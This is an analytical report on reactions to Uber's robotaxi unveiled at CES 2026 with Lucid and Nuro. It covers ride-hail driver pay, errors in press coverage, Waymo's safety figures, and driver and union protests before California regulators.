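# Reactions to Uber's CES 2026 robotaxi and what they said about the future of ride-hail drivers

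## What Uber showed in Las Vegas, and how its drivers are paid

Uber is an American company whose app matches riders with drivers. On 5 January 2026, at the CES consumer electronics show in Las Vegas, it unveiled a robotaxi, a taxi driven by software with no human driver aboard. Its partners were Lucid, which makes electric cars, and Nuro, which develops self-driving software. Ride-hail drivers carry passengers booked through services such as Uber and Lyft, usually as independent contractors. Uber intends to offer the robotaxi in the same app that gives its drivers work, so some commentators took the unveiling as a warning that those drivers would be replaced. Drivers and unions in the United States and Britain also protested against robotaxis in 2026, though many of them had Waymo in mind, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet and already ran a large robotaxi service. Later in the year,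 Uber began to campaign for rules that would keep human drivers on the road.

How much Uber's robotaxi threatens drivers depends on when it arrives, how many Uber deploys, and where the money from an ordinary Uber ride goes.

### The car and its owners

The vehicle is a Lucid Gravity, a large electric SUV that seats up to six passengers. Lucid (2026) called the version on show "production intent", meaning that it was close to the version the company expects to manufacture. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) are built into the bodywork and a low roof module that the companies call the halo. Lights on the halo display the rider's initials so that riders can find their car. An onboard Nvidia computer processes the sensor data.

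Uber designed the cabin. Riders can set the seat heating, climate and music on screens, contact a support team, or ask the car to pull over. Another display shows the surroundings detected by the sensors and the car's planned path. This is useful because there is no driver to ask why the car has stopped. GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026) describes one image in which the screen shows that the car is waiting for pedestrians before a right turn.

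Nuro's software does the driving. It is a "Level 4" system, meaning it can operate without human intervention under defined conditions (Sriram and Roy, 2026, *Lucid, Nuro, Uber debut robotaxi ahead of launch this year*, Reuters). The division of work between Nuro and Lucid is fairly precise. To slow down, the software requests a rate of deceleration, and Lucid's systems split the braking between the electric motors and the hydraulic brakes.

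Who will own the cars matters more to drivers. According to Nuro's page about the programme, Lucid installs the self-driving hardware on the production line at its factory in Casa Grande, Arizona, Uber licenses the software from Nuro, and Uber and outside fleet companies own and operate the finished vehicles. This is a change for Uber, whose human drivers bring their own cars. Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora Innovation in 2020 and has since signed deals with several developers to put their robotaxis on its app. It still does not own the driving technology in the Lucid, but it will own at least some of the cars.

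### A launch that slipped into 2027

The three companies announced their deal on 17 July 2025 and planned a first launch in a major American city in late 2026, according to O'Melveny (2025), the law firm that advised Lucid. In October 2025 they chose the San Francisco Bay Area. Nuro began testing on public roads there in December, with trained safety operators behind the wheel who could take over from the self-driving system. At CES the partners still planned to open the service before the end of 2026 if California's regulators approved it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Uber shows off its robotaxi heading for San Francisco* (2026).

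The plan at that point was for at least 20,000 cars in dozens of markets in the United States and abroad, according to Nuro. CBT News' *Lucid, Nuro and Uber debut luxury robotaxi at CES 2026* says up to 20,000 by 2032. Delivering 20,000 cars evenly from 2027 through 2032 would mean about 3,300 a year worldwide.

In April 2026, Uber raised its total investment in Lucid to $500 million, which gave it 11.5% of the carmaker, and increased its fleet commitment to at least 35,000 vehicles, according to Electrek (2026), a news site on electric transport. Electrek describes all of them as Gravitys, but according to Maxwell (2026), in *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area*, a report for the local news site SFist, the total includes midsize models that Lucid has yet to launch. Uber's larger plans include an alliance with Nvidia to deploy 100,000 robotaxis starting in 2027 and a deal with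 the carmaker Rivian that could bring as many as 50,000. Engadget's *Nuro approved to test its driverless Uber robotaxis on California roads* counts the Nuro cars as part of the 100,000, so adding these figures together would probably count some cars twice.

Far fewer cars were on the road. Lucid had delivered 75 engineering vehicles by early May, and the test fleet had passed 100 by late November, about 0.3% of the 35,000.

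The pace of the rollout depends largely on permits. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may run cars on public roads without a driver, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may carry passengers in them. Nuro received the DMV's permit for driverless testing in April 2026. Engadget reported that the permit allows Nuro to run empty cars at any hour in San Mateo and Santa Clara counties, south of San Francisco, at up to 45 mph. The Utilities Commission then let Nuro carry passengers in test vehicles with a safety operator present. Neither permit allows Nuro to charge for rides, which also requires a deployment permit from the DMV and a ride-hailing permit.

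Selected Uber employees began trying the service through the app in April, with safety operators still in the cars. On 24 November the companies announced that they had started tests with the driver's seat empty in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, all suburban cities in Santa Clara County. The two counties on the April permit do not include San Francisco, where Waymo's cars and Uber's drivers already compete for passengers. The partners plan to add more Bay Area cities in 2027 and expect Houston, where tests still have safety operators, to be their second American market.

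The same announcement moved the public launch to the first quarter of 2027 and said employees would take the first driverless rides before then. GeekRadar states explicitly that the launch was delayed, while most other coverage gives only the new date. In *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch*, a report for the car site InsideEVs, neither Maxwell nor Kothari mentions the two permits that paid service requires, so the new date may well depend on them too. At the start of December 2026, eleven months after the unveiling, the car had yet to take a fare from the public, so it did not cause any change in drivers' incomes that year.

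### How a ride-hail driver earns

Most of Uber's drivers in the United States work as independent contractors. They choose their hours and may refuse trips, and Uber pays them no hourly wage, overtime or holiday pay. They supply the car and pay for the loan or lease, fuel or charging, repairs, cleaning, and personal insurance for when they are not on a job (Uber arranges commercial cover for the trips themselves). Quartz, a business news site, compares them to the taxi owners Uber once undercut. Many of those owners had borrowed against their medallions, the tradable taxi licences that American cities issue, and still owed the money when the medallions collapsed in value. Ride-hail drivers have no medallions, but many have car loans, and their repayments don't fall when their earnings do.

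Roughly, the rider pays the fare through the app, the driver receives a payment for the trip plus any tip, and Uber keeps the remainder as its platform fee, which it uses to cover costs such as commercial insurance. In its early years Uber generally took a fixed percentage of the fare. In much of the United States it now sets the rider's price and the driver's offer separately, so the platform fee rate (the fee as a share of the fare) varies from trip to trip. When a driver accepts $12 for a trip, the rate is 25% if the rider paid $16 and 50% if the rider paid $24, though the driver's work is the same.

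Drivers earn nearly all of this money from trips. A driver parked outside an airport or heading back empty from a distant suburb generally earns nothing, even while online and available. California's Proposition 22, the 2020 ballot measure that kept app drivers as contractors, guarantees them 120% of the local minimum wage, but only for "engaged" time, which runs from accepting a request to the drop-off. New York City's minimum rates, introduced in 2019, pay more per mile and per minute to make up for the time that drivers typically spend without a passenger. In Britain, the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the Uber drivers who had brought the case were "workers", a status between employee and contractor, with a right to the minimum wage and holiday pay.

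Drivers therefore watch their utilisation, the share of their time online that they spend on trips. The arithmetic is simple. If *u* is utilisation, *r* is pay per hour on trips and *c* is the cost of running the car per hour online, then

net hourly earnings = *u* × *r* − *c*

In a hypothetical example, a driver who earns $35 for each hour on trips, spends 60% of working time on them and pays $6 an hour to run the car nets $15 an hour. If that share drops to 55% and the running costs stay the same, gross pay falls from $21 to $19.25 an hour, or about 8%, and net pay falls to $13.25, or almost 12%. Net pay falls by a larger percentage because the running costs don't fall with earnings, and a monthly car payment would make the percentage loss larger still. Robotaxis can therefore hurt drivers well before they replace any of them, by taking enough trips to lengthen the wait between jobs.

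### What changes when nobody is driving

A robotaxi has no driver to pay, and on most trips the driver's pay is the largest part of the fare. Uber and its partners gain less than that amount, because drivers also covered the car's expenses out of their pay. Uber or a fleet company must now buy, insure, charge, clean and repair the car, and Nuro is paid for its software. How these companies will divide the fare is not public, nor is the price of the robotaxi.

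Kothari puts the starting price of an ordinary Gravity, without any self-driving equipment, at $81,750, and concludes that the robotaxi will need high utilisation to earn that back. Spread over five years, that price comes to about $45 a day, which is a little over $2 a ride at 20 rides a day, or about $4.50 at ten. The self-driving hardware, licence, electricity, insurance and depots are additional costs. The Gravity's range of up to 450 miles should help somewhat, since a car that stops less often to charge can spend more of the day carrying passengers.

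Robotaxis have idle time too, and the company can end up bearing a lot of it. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) analysed Waymo's California state filings for the third quarter of 2026. The cars drove 33.3 million miles, 47.9% of them without a rider, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. The average ride was 4.25 miles long and came with nearly four empty miles. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that cars were out preparing for new territory, but acknowledges that the data cannot show which explanation is right. Empty driving also takes staff time. Waymo's remote team helped cars about 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both quarters, which suggests that the need for help grows with distance driven, with or without a rider.

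Human drivers have empty miles too, but they pay for those miles themselves. An extra driver waiting for work costs Uber almost nothing and may even help it, since riders get picked up sooner. A waiting robotaxi costs its owner money every hour, which gives Uber a new reason to care which vehicle gets the next trip. On a hybrid network, meaning a ride-hail service that sends either a human driver or a robotaxi, the obvious way to recover the price of the cars is to keep them busy all day and call on people at rush hour, in bad weather and on routes the software cannot handle. Uber has not said that it will assign trips this way, and fleet companies that own some of the cars might press for other terms. But owning robotaxis creates an incentive to do so, and that would leave drivers with the less predictable part of the work.

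It is not yet clear whether robotaxis are cheaper overall. Quartz reports a median cost of $3.25 a mile for human-driven rides and a projection that robotaxis will undercut it by more than 60%, to below $1.30. No robotaxi business operates at that price yet, and Waymo's owner, Alphabet, is a long way from showing a profit at it. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026), a Fortune article, reports that Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. The division includes other businesses, so the loss is not all Waymo's, and a company expanding quickly would lose money in any case.

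### The robotaxis that drivers already knew

When Uber showed its robotaxi in Las Vegas, drivers in several American cities had been sharing the road with Waymo's robotaxis for some time. Waymo quadrupled its trips in 2025. Early in 2026 it was providing roughly 400,000 paid rides a week in about half a dozen cities, and it expected to pass a million a week by the end of the year.

Waymo has grown considerably since. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026), a post on a blog about self-driving cars, counts 13 metropolitan areas where Waymo was operating commercially by 1 September 2026, when service opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver. The number in the title would mean more than 900,000 rides a week, but it is uncertain because Waymo does not publish its fleet numbers and Herger was relaying Bloomberg's attempt to estimate them. Maxwell puts the fleet at roughly 4,000 vehicles in late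 November. The 35,000 cars in Uber's plan with Lucid would be nearly nine times as many.

The most reliable recent count of Waymo's rides covers only California, where the company completed 1,528,823 rides in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That is a record for the state, 50% above the same month a year earlier, and not far below Waymo's weekly rate for the whole country at the start of the year. But rides dipped in July and August, around the end of a pause of more than two months in freeway driving, and September's weekly rate was only about 8% above April's. Uber and Lyft drivers in Los Angeles have been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived, according to *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) on the local news site LAist, but the timing alone cannot establish the cause.

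Uber's relationship with Waymo makes it harder to tell which company a protest is aimed at. In most places the two compete, and riders book Waymo's cars in Waymo's own app. In Austin and Atlanta, riders book Waymo's cars through Uber, but Waymo plans to switch to its own app there in January 2028. Uber also reportedly began offering rides in Las Vegas in robotaxis from Amazon's Zoox in November 2026. Drivers in these three cities can therefore lose trips to robotaxis that Uber dispatches, even though the car shown at CES is not yet in service.

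## How the press wrote about drivers in the first week

Most journalists who covered the unveiling wrote about the new car, but two writers focused on drivers. City AM's *Uber’s robotaxi launch and the end of the chatty driver* is a half-humorous farewell to the driver as company for the passenger. In *The "End of the Steering Wheel" Era*, an undated column for the car site Torque News, the technology analyst Rob Enderle predicts the end of the occupation. Neither piece quotes a driver. Both contain factual errors, which bear more on how soon drivers would lose work than on whether they will.

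### The driver called Gary

City AM, a London business newspaper, opens its article by describing a ride with "a driver named Gary", including a shared silence, some grumbling about the traffic on Oxford Street and unrequested life advice. Gary is an invented character who represents both London's licensed black-cab drivers, whom passengers can hail in the street, and Uber drivers in San Francisco. City AM writes that Uber made it clear at CES that "Gary is being forced to retire" and that a six-passenger electric SUV will replace him. It adds that by removing the steering wheel along with the driver, Uber is "finally attempting to solve its labour problem".

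The article does not explain what the labour problem is. It could be the cost of paying drivers, or their legal status in Britain and the obligations that come with it. If the problem is cost, Uber gains from every trip that a robotaxi can do more cheaply, and drivers keep the other trips. If it is legal status, a mixed fleet solves little, because Uber would still have those obligations to every driver it kept.

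Five weeks after CES, Uber described plans for a mixed fleet. In Axios' *Uber sees opportunity, not threat, in robotaxis* (2026), the company argues that robotaxis provide a steady base of supply while people cover busy hours, weekends and big events. This is a general pattern, not a rule for assigning individual trips. Uber also had a commercial reason to promote it, because Waymo and Tesla have no such pool of drivers. The plan still requires some drivers, but it may leave them fewer and less regular hours, a possibility that City AM does not consider.

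The writer's only first-hand evidence is a San Francisco ride in a Waymo, a competitor's car. The trip cost $13.43, "roughly 28 per cent more" than an Uber with a driver. The writer found it smooth and slightly unnerving, and calls it the "introvert's ultimate dream" because nobody asks where you are from.

The ride was probably not recent. City AM's *I tried a self-driving taxi ahead of Waymo’s UK debut*, published in October 2025, describes a San Francisco trip in much the same words, down to the seat belt clicking over an empty seat. It gives the fare as $14.43, against $11.26 for Uber, the same 28% difference. A fare of $13.43 would be only 19% more than $11.26, so the January article very likely reuses the October ride with one digit of the fare wrong. If so, the ride at the centre of an article about Uber's new car took place at least eleven weeks before Uber showed that car in Las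 Vegas.

City AM then turns to a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymos sat at a junction with their hazard lights blinking while human drivers steered around them. The writer says that at such moments you would give anything for Gary, who can get through a four-way stop without asking customer support for permission. This is the best evidence in the article because it describes a real event that human drivers handled better than the software did. The article also blames the stalled cars for gridlock across the city, which probably overstates their role, since a blackout also turns off traffic lights and slows everyone down.

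Only one sentence in the article is about how drivers are faring. The writer says investors finally have the promise of a consistent profit, but for drivers the plan means "looming, mounting pressure". (Uber has in fact been profitable since 2023.) The article ends with the writer stepping out of the Waymo, glad to have avoided the stress of traffic but missing the world's Garys "just a bit". The writer doesn't mention what Gary earns, whether he owes money on his car or what he thinks of the robotaxi.

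City AM could have found real drivers to ask. On 13 January it reported fury in Uber drivers' private messaging groups over a new contract, which Uber had designed to avoid a large VAT bill. Some drivers were threatening to move to rival apps or go back to driving black cabs.

On 8 January the paper also ran a cooler assessment, Paul Armstrong's column *Robotaxis are coming*, which compared the modest number of robotaxis that Uber planned for London with the size of the workforce. The city has more than 100,000 licensed private-hire drivers, who may take only pre-booked passengers, and before 2022 about 45,000 of them worked regularly for Uber. Armstrong concluded that robotaxis "will not replace a workforce overnight". When Uber started a London service later in 2026, it had 15 cars, each with a safety driver, according to Eastern Eye's *Uber's robotaxis cost the same as a normal ride*.

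But Armstrong did not think drivers' jobs were safe. He expected driving to "fragment, not disappear", with people working in remote support or rescuing stuck cars, as a new layer of gig workers who take on risk without stability. He did not estimate how many of these jobs there would be. Still, a driver could learn more from this than from Gary's retirement, because Armstrong describes the work that might be left and warns that it could be worse.

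### Enderle's forecast

Enderle sees the CES announcement as "the beginning of the end for the traditional human-driven gig economy". His argument is economic, which makes it easier to test than City AM's. He writes that about 75% of a rider's fare goes to the driver, so without drivers Uber could in theory cut prices by half or more and still increase its margin.

On a $20 fare, the driver might get $15 and Uber $5. If Uber halves the price to $10 and still keeps $5, only $5 remains for the software, the remote staff and the car's expenses, which the driver used to cover out of the $15. Robotaxis may become cheap enough for this to work, but Enderle does not show that they will.

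Enderle's timetable has three stages. Until 2030, human drivers and robotaxis share the work, with the humans covering rural areas, extreme weather and unusual situations. Between 2030 and 2035, the cost of a robotaxi ride falls below $0.50 a mile, and there is no longer an economic reason to use human drivers. By 2040, human drivers are "largely eliminated", a forecast he attributes to most experts, including Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi.

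Khosrowshahi is the only one of these experts Enderle names, and his public remarks are weaker than that. Slashdot's *Uber CEO Says Robotaxis Could Displace Drivers in 10 To 15 Years* relays a September 2025 comment that matches Enderle's date but is less certain. In a podcast interview covered by Fortune (2026) in February, Khosrowshahi said that robots might do most of Uber's trips in 15 to 20 years, and "probably not 10 years from now". That would be the early or mid-2040s, and human drivers could still have many of the trips. If Uber's total trips doubled and robots did half, human drivers would have as many trips as before.

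Enderle expects insurance and legislation to complete the replacement of human drivers. Once robotaxis are ten times safer than people, he argues, insuring a human-driven commercial vehicle will become prohibitively expensive, and some cities may ban human drivers from crowded districts. The insurance argument is doubtful, because a driver's premium depends mainly on the claims the insurer expects from similar drivers, and those don't rise when other cars crash less. They might fall if the robotaxis nearby are better at avoiding collisions. A ban would remove drivers, but it is a political choice, and Enderle names no city that was considering one.

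### Reports that left drivers out

The news agencies covered the launch as a business and technology story. Sriram and Roy, for Reuters, explained that Lucid needed the deal because demand for electric cars in the United States was slowing and the company was spending cash heavily. The AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News focused on Uber's rivalry with Waymo in their shared home city. The only drivers mentioned in either report are the people supervising the tests. The local site SFist (2026) and Gizmodo's *Uber’s Not Done With Self-Driving Cars Just Yet* likewise discussed features and competitors but not jobs.

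The trade press left drivers out too, which is more surprising. *Lucid, Nuro and Uber unveil production-intent robo-taxi at CES 2026*, on the British taxi-trade site TaxiPoint, lists the sensors, screens and testing methods. It notes that the six-seat cabin suits premium and group travel better than single passengers. A driver might infer that the car would first compete for larger and more expensive jobs, but TaxiPoint does not draw that conclusion. Lucci's *Uber Unveils Lucid/Nuro Premium Robotaxi at CES 2026* ran in Chauffeur Driven, a magazine for the American limousine business, whose readers sell these larger, more expensive rides. It mentions that Waymo's cars have become a tourist attraction but does not discuss what a premium robotaxi would do to chauffeurs. CBT News, which serves car dealers, also kept to the product and the size of the order. Much of this coverage describes the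 cabin and sensors the way the companies' own material does, which may be why it leaves out drivers.

In a consumer guide published later in January, Fox News promised quieter trips, steadier driving and better availability at peak times. The promise about peak times fits poorly with Uber's plan to have human drivers cover the peaks. City AM treated the quiet as a loss, but Fox presents it as a benefit. The luxury blog 2LUXURY2 is blunter in *Autonomous luxury taxi service debuted at CES 2026*, which compares the initials on the car's roof to a chauffeur's name sign at the airport, "minus the awkward small talk".

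The Rideshare Guy, a site for ride-hail drivers, was among the calmer outlets. Its newsletter told readers to expect a modest start of about 100 vehicles aimed at the top of the market, because each Gravity costs roughly $100,000. It contrasted this with the rest of the industry, which was trying to cut costs and build large fleets. This near-term outlook is more useful than a forecast for 2040 to a driver deciding whether to take out a five-year car loan.

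### The steering wheel, the fleet and the safety figure

Uber's robotaxi has a steering wheel, but City AM and Enderle both treat it as missing and use its absence as a symbol of the missing driver. SFist's report of 6 January mentions a 34-inch curved display behind the wheel, and Gizmodo contrasted the car with Amazon's Zoox, which has none. A photograph GeekRadar published in November 2026, when driverless tests began, shows the wheel still in place.

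The steering wheel lets a safety operator take over during testing and lets a person move the car if the software fails. Federal rules also discourage manufacturers from removing the controls. CBT News reported in June 2026 that the American road safety regulator had proposed dropping its requirement for manual brake pedals in vehicles designed to run only without a human driver. The wheel doesn't protect drivers' jobs, since Waymo's cars also have steering wheels and carry passengers without a driver. We can therefore learn very little about employment from whether a robotaxi has one.

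The error about the fleet is more serious. City AM gives Uber's goal as 100,000 robotaxis "by 2027", but 2027 is the year the rollout is due to begin. Uber and Nvidia announced the plan on 28 October 2025, more than two months before CES. AFP's *Uber partners with Nvidia to deploy 100,000 robotaxis* (2025) reported that they would deploy the cars "starting in 2027", and Bloomberg's *Uber Eyes 100,000 Nvidia-Based Robotaxis Starting in 2027* (2025) described a goal to "eventually" have that many. Gizmodo's *Nvidia and Uber Say They’re Building a 100,000-Vehicle Robotaxi Network* reported that the companies had set no date for reaching the total.

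Like City AM, Storyboard18 got the date wrong. Its story, which also raised the future of human drivers, said 100,000 cars would arrive "by 2027", although it also described the rollout as beginning that year. The mistake turns an open-ended ambition into a deadline at most two years away. Waymo had about 2,000 cars when Uber and Nvidia made their announcement, so meeting that deadline would have meant building a fleet fifty times as large as Waymo's. In December, City AM had reported that Bolt, a European rival of Uber, wanted 100,000 driverless cars by 2035, a more ordinary timescale for a fleet of that size.

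City AM also leaves out the smaller plan, for 20,000 or more vehicles, that the car in Las Vegas was part of. Enderle gets the start date right but presents the plan for 100,000 cars as a CES announcement by Nvidia, Uber and Lucid. That plan had been announced ten weeks earlier and covered several carmakers. He also says that Nvidia's new Alpamayo model powers the Gravity. Nvidia did present Alpamayo at the show, but this car runs on Nuro's software.

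City AM's safety figure is better supported. The paper calls the robotaxi arguably safer and cites Waymo's claim of 85% fewer injuries than with human drivers. This matches a Waymo study described in TechYes (2023), which found that over 7.13 million driverless miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco, Waymo's cars were 6.7 times less likely than human drivers to be in a crash that injured someone. That result was old by January 2026. In City AM's October article, a Waymo spokesman had already given a newer figure of five times fewer injury-causing collisions (an 80% reduction) over more than 100 million miles. Waymo now puts the reduction at 82%.

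In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, published its own analysis, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. It used crash reports that self-driving companies had filed with the federal regulator from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then kept the crashes they judged an ordinary person would have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo. Compared with human drivers in the same places, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. City AM's figure of 85% was therefore roughly right, but a little high. In the study, 85% is the reduction in single-vehicle crashes.

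The results varied widely by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, on a small sample. The results also depend heavily on filtering, since the researchers counted only 22% of 736 incidents, across all companies, as serious enough to report. They had a good reason to filter, because people fail to report about half of their crashes while companies report nearly all of theirs, but another team could choose a different threshold.

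For drivers, the comparison group is a bigger problem. IIHS compared Waymo with human drivers in general, including drunk and exhausted ones, and people who drive for a living may do better or worse than that average. The study also doesn't show that Uber's Gravity is safe, because the car runs on different software. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate their crash rates. It is therefore unknown whether the Gravity is safer than a ride-hail driver.

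Enderle's claim that Waymo is approaching "10x safer" depends on which crashes you count. The IIHS result for injuries amounts to about five times safer. The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin, whose analysis appears in eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*, found 80% fewer crashes with any injury, which is also five times safer, and 91% fewer with serious injuries, or about eleven times safer.

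### What a passenger loses

City AM's main concern is companionship, yet its own writer had paid 28% extra for a ride without it. Novelty explains some of that, and one journalist's choice is weak evidence of what riders want, but the other evidence doesn't suggest that many would insist on having a driver to talk to. City AM's October article cites a 2024 survey by the RAC Foundation, a British motoring charity, in which 45% of Londoners were open to riding in a driverless vehicle and 38% were uneasy, mainly about safety. Wayve, the British company that supplies the software for Uber's London service, expects passengers to stop noticing the empty seat within minutes, though it has a commercial interest in saying so. Uber charges the same for a robotaxi in London as for an ordinary ride, according to Eastern Eye, so price doesn't affect the choice. But the service can't yet show how much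 riders value a driver, because every one of those cars still has a person at the wheel.

There is a better version of City AM's argument. *Waymo's self-driving cars are crashing and shrieking*, a June 2026 column on the news site Newswav, argues that there is something distasteful about tech workers automating away one of the few places where they have to face the people whose services they rely on. If that contact is good for a city, no single passenger would pay to keep that benefit, so riders could all choose the robotaxi and still end up worse off. But the contact was never quite equal, because a driver who depends on tips and ratings can't easily tell a passenger to be quiet, and some of Gary's cheerfulness is unpaid work.

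City AM's argument about local knowledge is weaker. The writer complains that you cannot ask a Lucid Gravity for the best spot in Soho, but a passenger with the Uber app can look it up on their phone. The example also fits black-cab drivers better than the private-hire drivers who carry most of Uber's London passengers. Black-cab drivers spend years learning London's streets for a test called the Knowledge. *Self-driving taxis hit London* (Chan, 2026) starts from this test. Private-hire drivers do not have to pass it, and many of them follow a navigation app.

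Physical help is harder to replace. TaxiPoint quotes the Mayor of London on what taxi drivers provide, including help with luggage and support for older or disabled passengers. A robotaxi cannot carry a suitcase to the door or steady someone on the kerb. Some disabled people may still benefit. Robin Spinks of the Royal National Institute of Blind People told City AM in October that driverless cars could allow blind and partially sighted people to travel spontaneously and with new independence. But initials in lights on the roof are no use to a blind passenger, who will need another way to find the car. A human driver can simply call the passenger's name.

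If a Gravity breaks down, the passenger can also contact a support team, and somebody may come out to the car, as Armstrong expects. This still takes people, but far fewer than one driver per car, and they may be miles away. That is probably enough on an ordinary day, but City AM is right that a driver in each car is worth much more in a blackout, when hundreds of cars may need help at once.

None of these losses will keep drivers in work unless riders choose human drivers often enough or lawmakers require them.

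### An unveiling as evidence about jobs

The Las Vegas show established that the project was well advanced. Uber's commitment to buy cars is stronger evidence than a display stand, because backing out can cost money. But Uber would have shown much the same car whether robotaxis were going to take 5% of its trips by 2035 or 80%, so drivers can't use the event to judge which outcome to prepare for.

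Uber's own record is another reason for caution. It was testing self-driving cars in San Francisco a decade earlier, but Maxwell recalls that it abandoned the programme after a fatal crash in Arizona and a lawsuit over trade secrets. A driver who quit because of those first tests would have given up years of fares unnecessarily.

That history is less reassuring than it would have been in 2020, because Waymo has since shown that a robotaxi service can work at scale. Uber also had a real incentive to replace drivers before CES, and Enderle's point about that incentive is better supported than his dates. Better evidence about jobs comes from cities where robotaxis already carry passengers, and from the drivers who compete with them.

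## What drivers and unions said in January 2026

Several drivers and unions spoke publicly about robotaxis in the weeks around the unveiling, but very few, if any, named Uber's car. The Transport Workers Union (TWU), whose members include American transit and airline workers, sent two leaders to CES and wrote about the show without mentioning Uber, Lucid or Nuro. Four days after the unveiling, ride-hail drivers protested against Waymo in San Francisco.

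### The Transport Workers Union at CES

The union's visitors, secretary-treasurer Jerome Lafragola and Curtis Tate, an administrative vice president, gave their impressions in the January issue of the Transport Workers Union's *Transportation Technology Newsletter* (2026). Lafragola noticed many more self-driving concepts than in earlier years. Tate said that the vehicles had looked robotic at first and that companies were now "adding these luxury elements to them". He named no vehicle and may not have meant the Gravity, though the description would fit it. According to TaxiPoint, the Gravity was on public display in Las Vegas until 8 January.

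His complaint about how the cars drive applies more to Waymo than to Uber. He said companies keep talking about improved guidance systems, but the technology isn't good enough if a car won't stop for a school bus or takes passengers into an area police have cordoned off. Elsewhere in the newsletter, the union accuses Waymo of driving past stopped school buses. Uber's Gravity had been on public roads for only about a month, with safety operators aboard.

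The union wrote that threats to jobs were "on full display" at CES, and it accused technology companies of wanting to cut labour costs as far as possible. Lafragola welcomed technology that helps workers do a job safely or efficiently, but objected when it "just takes jobs". He and Tate wanted unions to press for laws based on that distinction. Their warning covered the whole economy, including work that the humanoid robots at the show might do, and they did not estimate how many driving jobs were at risk or how soon.

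Another item in the newsletter suggests that the union had most at stake in transit jobs. The federal government was putting more than $6 million into a driverless shuttle service near Atlanta, with eight vehicles due to start in 2027. Tate argued that transit operators also act as first responders when passengers become unruly or there is an emergency on the road. This argument is stronger for a bus full of strangers than for a taxi carrying one party, and the jobs Tate was defending come with an employer and usually a union contract. Most ride-hail drivers have neither, and the drivers in San Francisco made a different case.

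### The protest against Waymo

On Friday 9 January, about two dozen drivers and supporters gathered outside the San Francisco offices of the California Public Utilities Commission, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). They gave speeches and held signs calling for safer streets while a steady stream of Waymos drove past. The California Gig Workers Union, a drivers' group affiliated with the Service Employees International Union, wanted robotaxis off the streets until the companies had dealt with safety concerns. Waymo replied that its mission was to be "the world's most trusted driver". The commission declined to comment on the protest.

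The Associated Press' own headline, *Lyft and Uber drivers protest Waymo robotaxis as California considers further regulations* (2026), named Waymo as the target. The Independent's *Lyft and Uber drivers protest over rise of self-driving robotaxis* (2026) left Waymo out of the headline but named it in the first sentence. Someone who saw only The Independent's headline, days after the news from Las Vegas, could easily have assumed that Uber's drivers were protesting against Uber.

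All the incidents in the report involved Waymo. In September 2025 one of its cars made an illegal U-turn in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, and the police could not write a ticket because there was no driver. In October a Waymo killed Kit Kat, a well-known neighbourhood cat. On 20 December stalled Waymos blocked streets during a power cut, and the company paused its service.

Reporters quoted one driver, Joseph Augusto, who had driven full-time for Uber and Lyft for ten years and completed more than 25,000 rides. "I personally am not against technology; what I am against is unfair treatment," he said. He argued that robotaxi companies don't seem to have to meet the same standards as drivers.

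Augusto had been making this argument since before CES. He made it in SEIU 521's *“Our Streets Are Not Testing Grounds,” Uber and Lyft Driver Warns*, a statement his union issued the day after the power cut. Human drivers who make mistakes get tickets or lose the right to drive, he said, and robotaxis should face at least the same standard because nobody is behind the wheel to take responsibility. He wanted Waymo's cars off the streets until an independent investigation had examined how the software made decisions that night, whether remote support worked, and how the stalled cars affected emergency crews. Before the cars returned, the investigators would also have to publish their findings and Waymo would have to prove that it had fixed the problem.

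The protest's main demand was therefore public about two weeks before Uber showed its car. The unveiling may have increased reporters' interest, but it did not start the dispute.

### What the commission was deciding

The drivers chose the commission because it regulates both robotaxis and Uber and Lyft trips in California. In 2025 it had opened a proceeding to update its robotaxi rules. The prehearing conference, a meeting to discuss which questions the proceeding should cover, was on 9 January.

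The California Public Utilities Commission was not due to vote on Waymo's permit that day. Judge Robert Mason told the drivers that the purpose was to gather information and "not make final decisions today", according to the transcript, *Prehearing Conference* (2026). He also preferred to call their gathering "perhaps a rally" rather than a protest. Commissioner Matthew Baker said the previous proceeding had lasted more than a dozen years and he wanted this one to be much shorter. The parties had until 30 January to file further comments and until 13 February to reply.

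Baker's priorities were passenger safety, cooperation with other agencies, rules that could change with the technology, and efficient regulation. The judge asked about the power cut, children riding alone, shared rides, customer support, airports, and how a company gets a suspended permit back. Neither asked how robotaxis were affecting drivers' work.

Augusto and Cindy Reyes, who spoke for the drivers' union and three SEIU locals, kept to the commission's subjects. Augusto said he had been stuck behind a frozen Waymo in heavy rain on 20 December, and that Waymos running red lights had nearly hit him on two other occasions. Nobody tested these accounts at the conference. Reyes proposed a range of penalties. The commission could suspend a permit while it investigated a serious violation, keep the cars out of school zones, or limit them to certain hours or weather. These proposals were more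 detailed than the demand made outside, and some would have left Waymo's cars on the road.

Waymo's lawyer, Jack Stoddard, gave the company's explanation for why some of its cars waited in the road during the power cut. The software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. With nearly a third of the city without power, the cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Stoddard said the fleet had still passed thousands of dark signals successfully and that Waymo was changing the software to depend less on remote confirmation.

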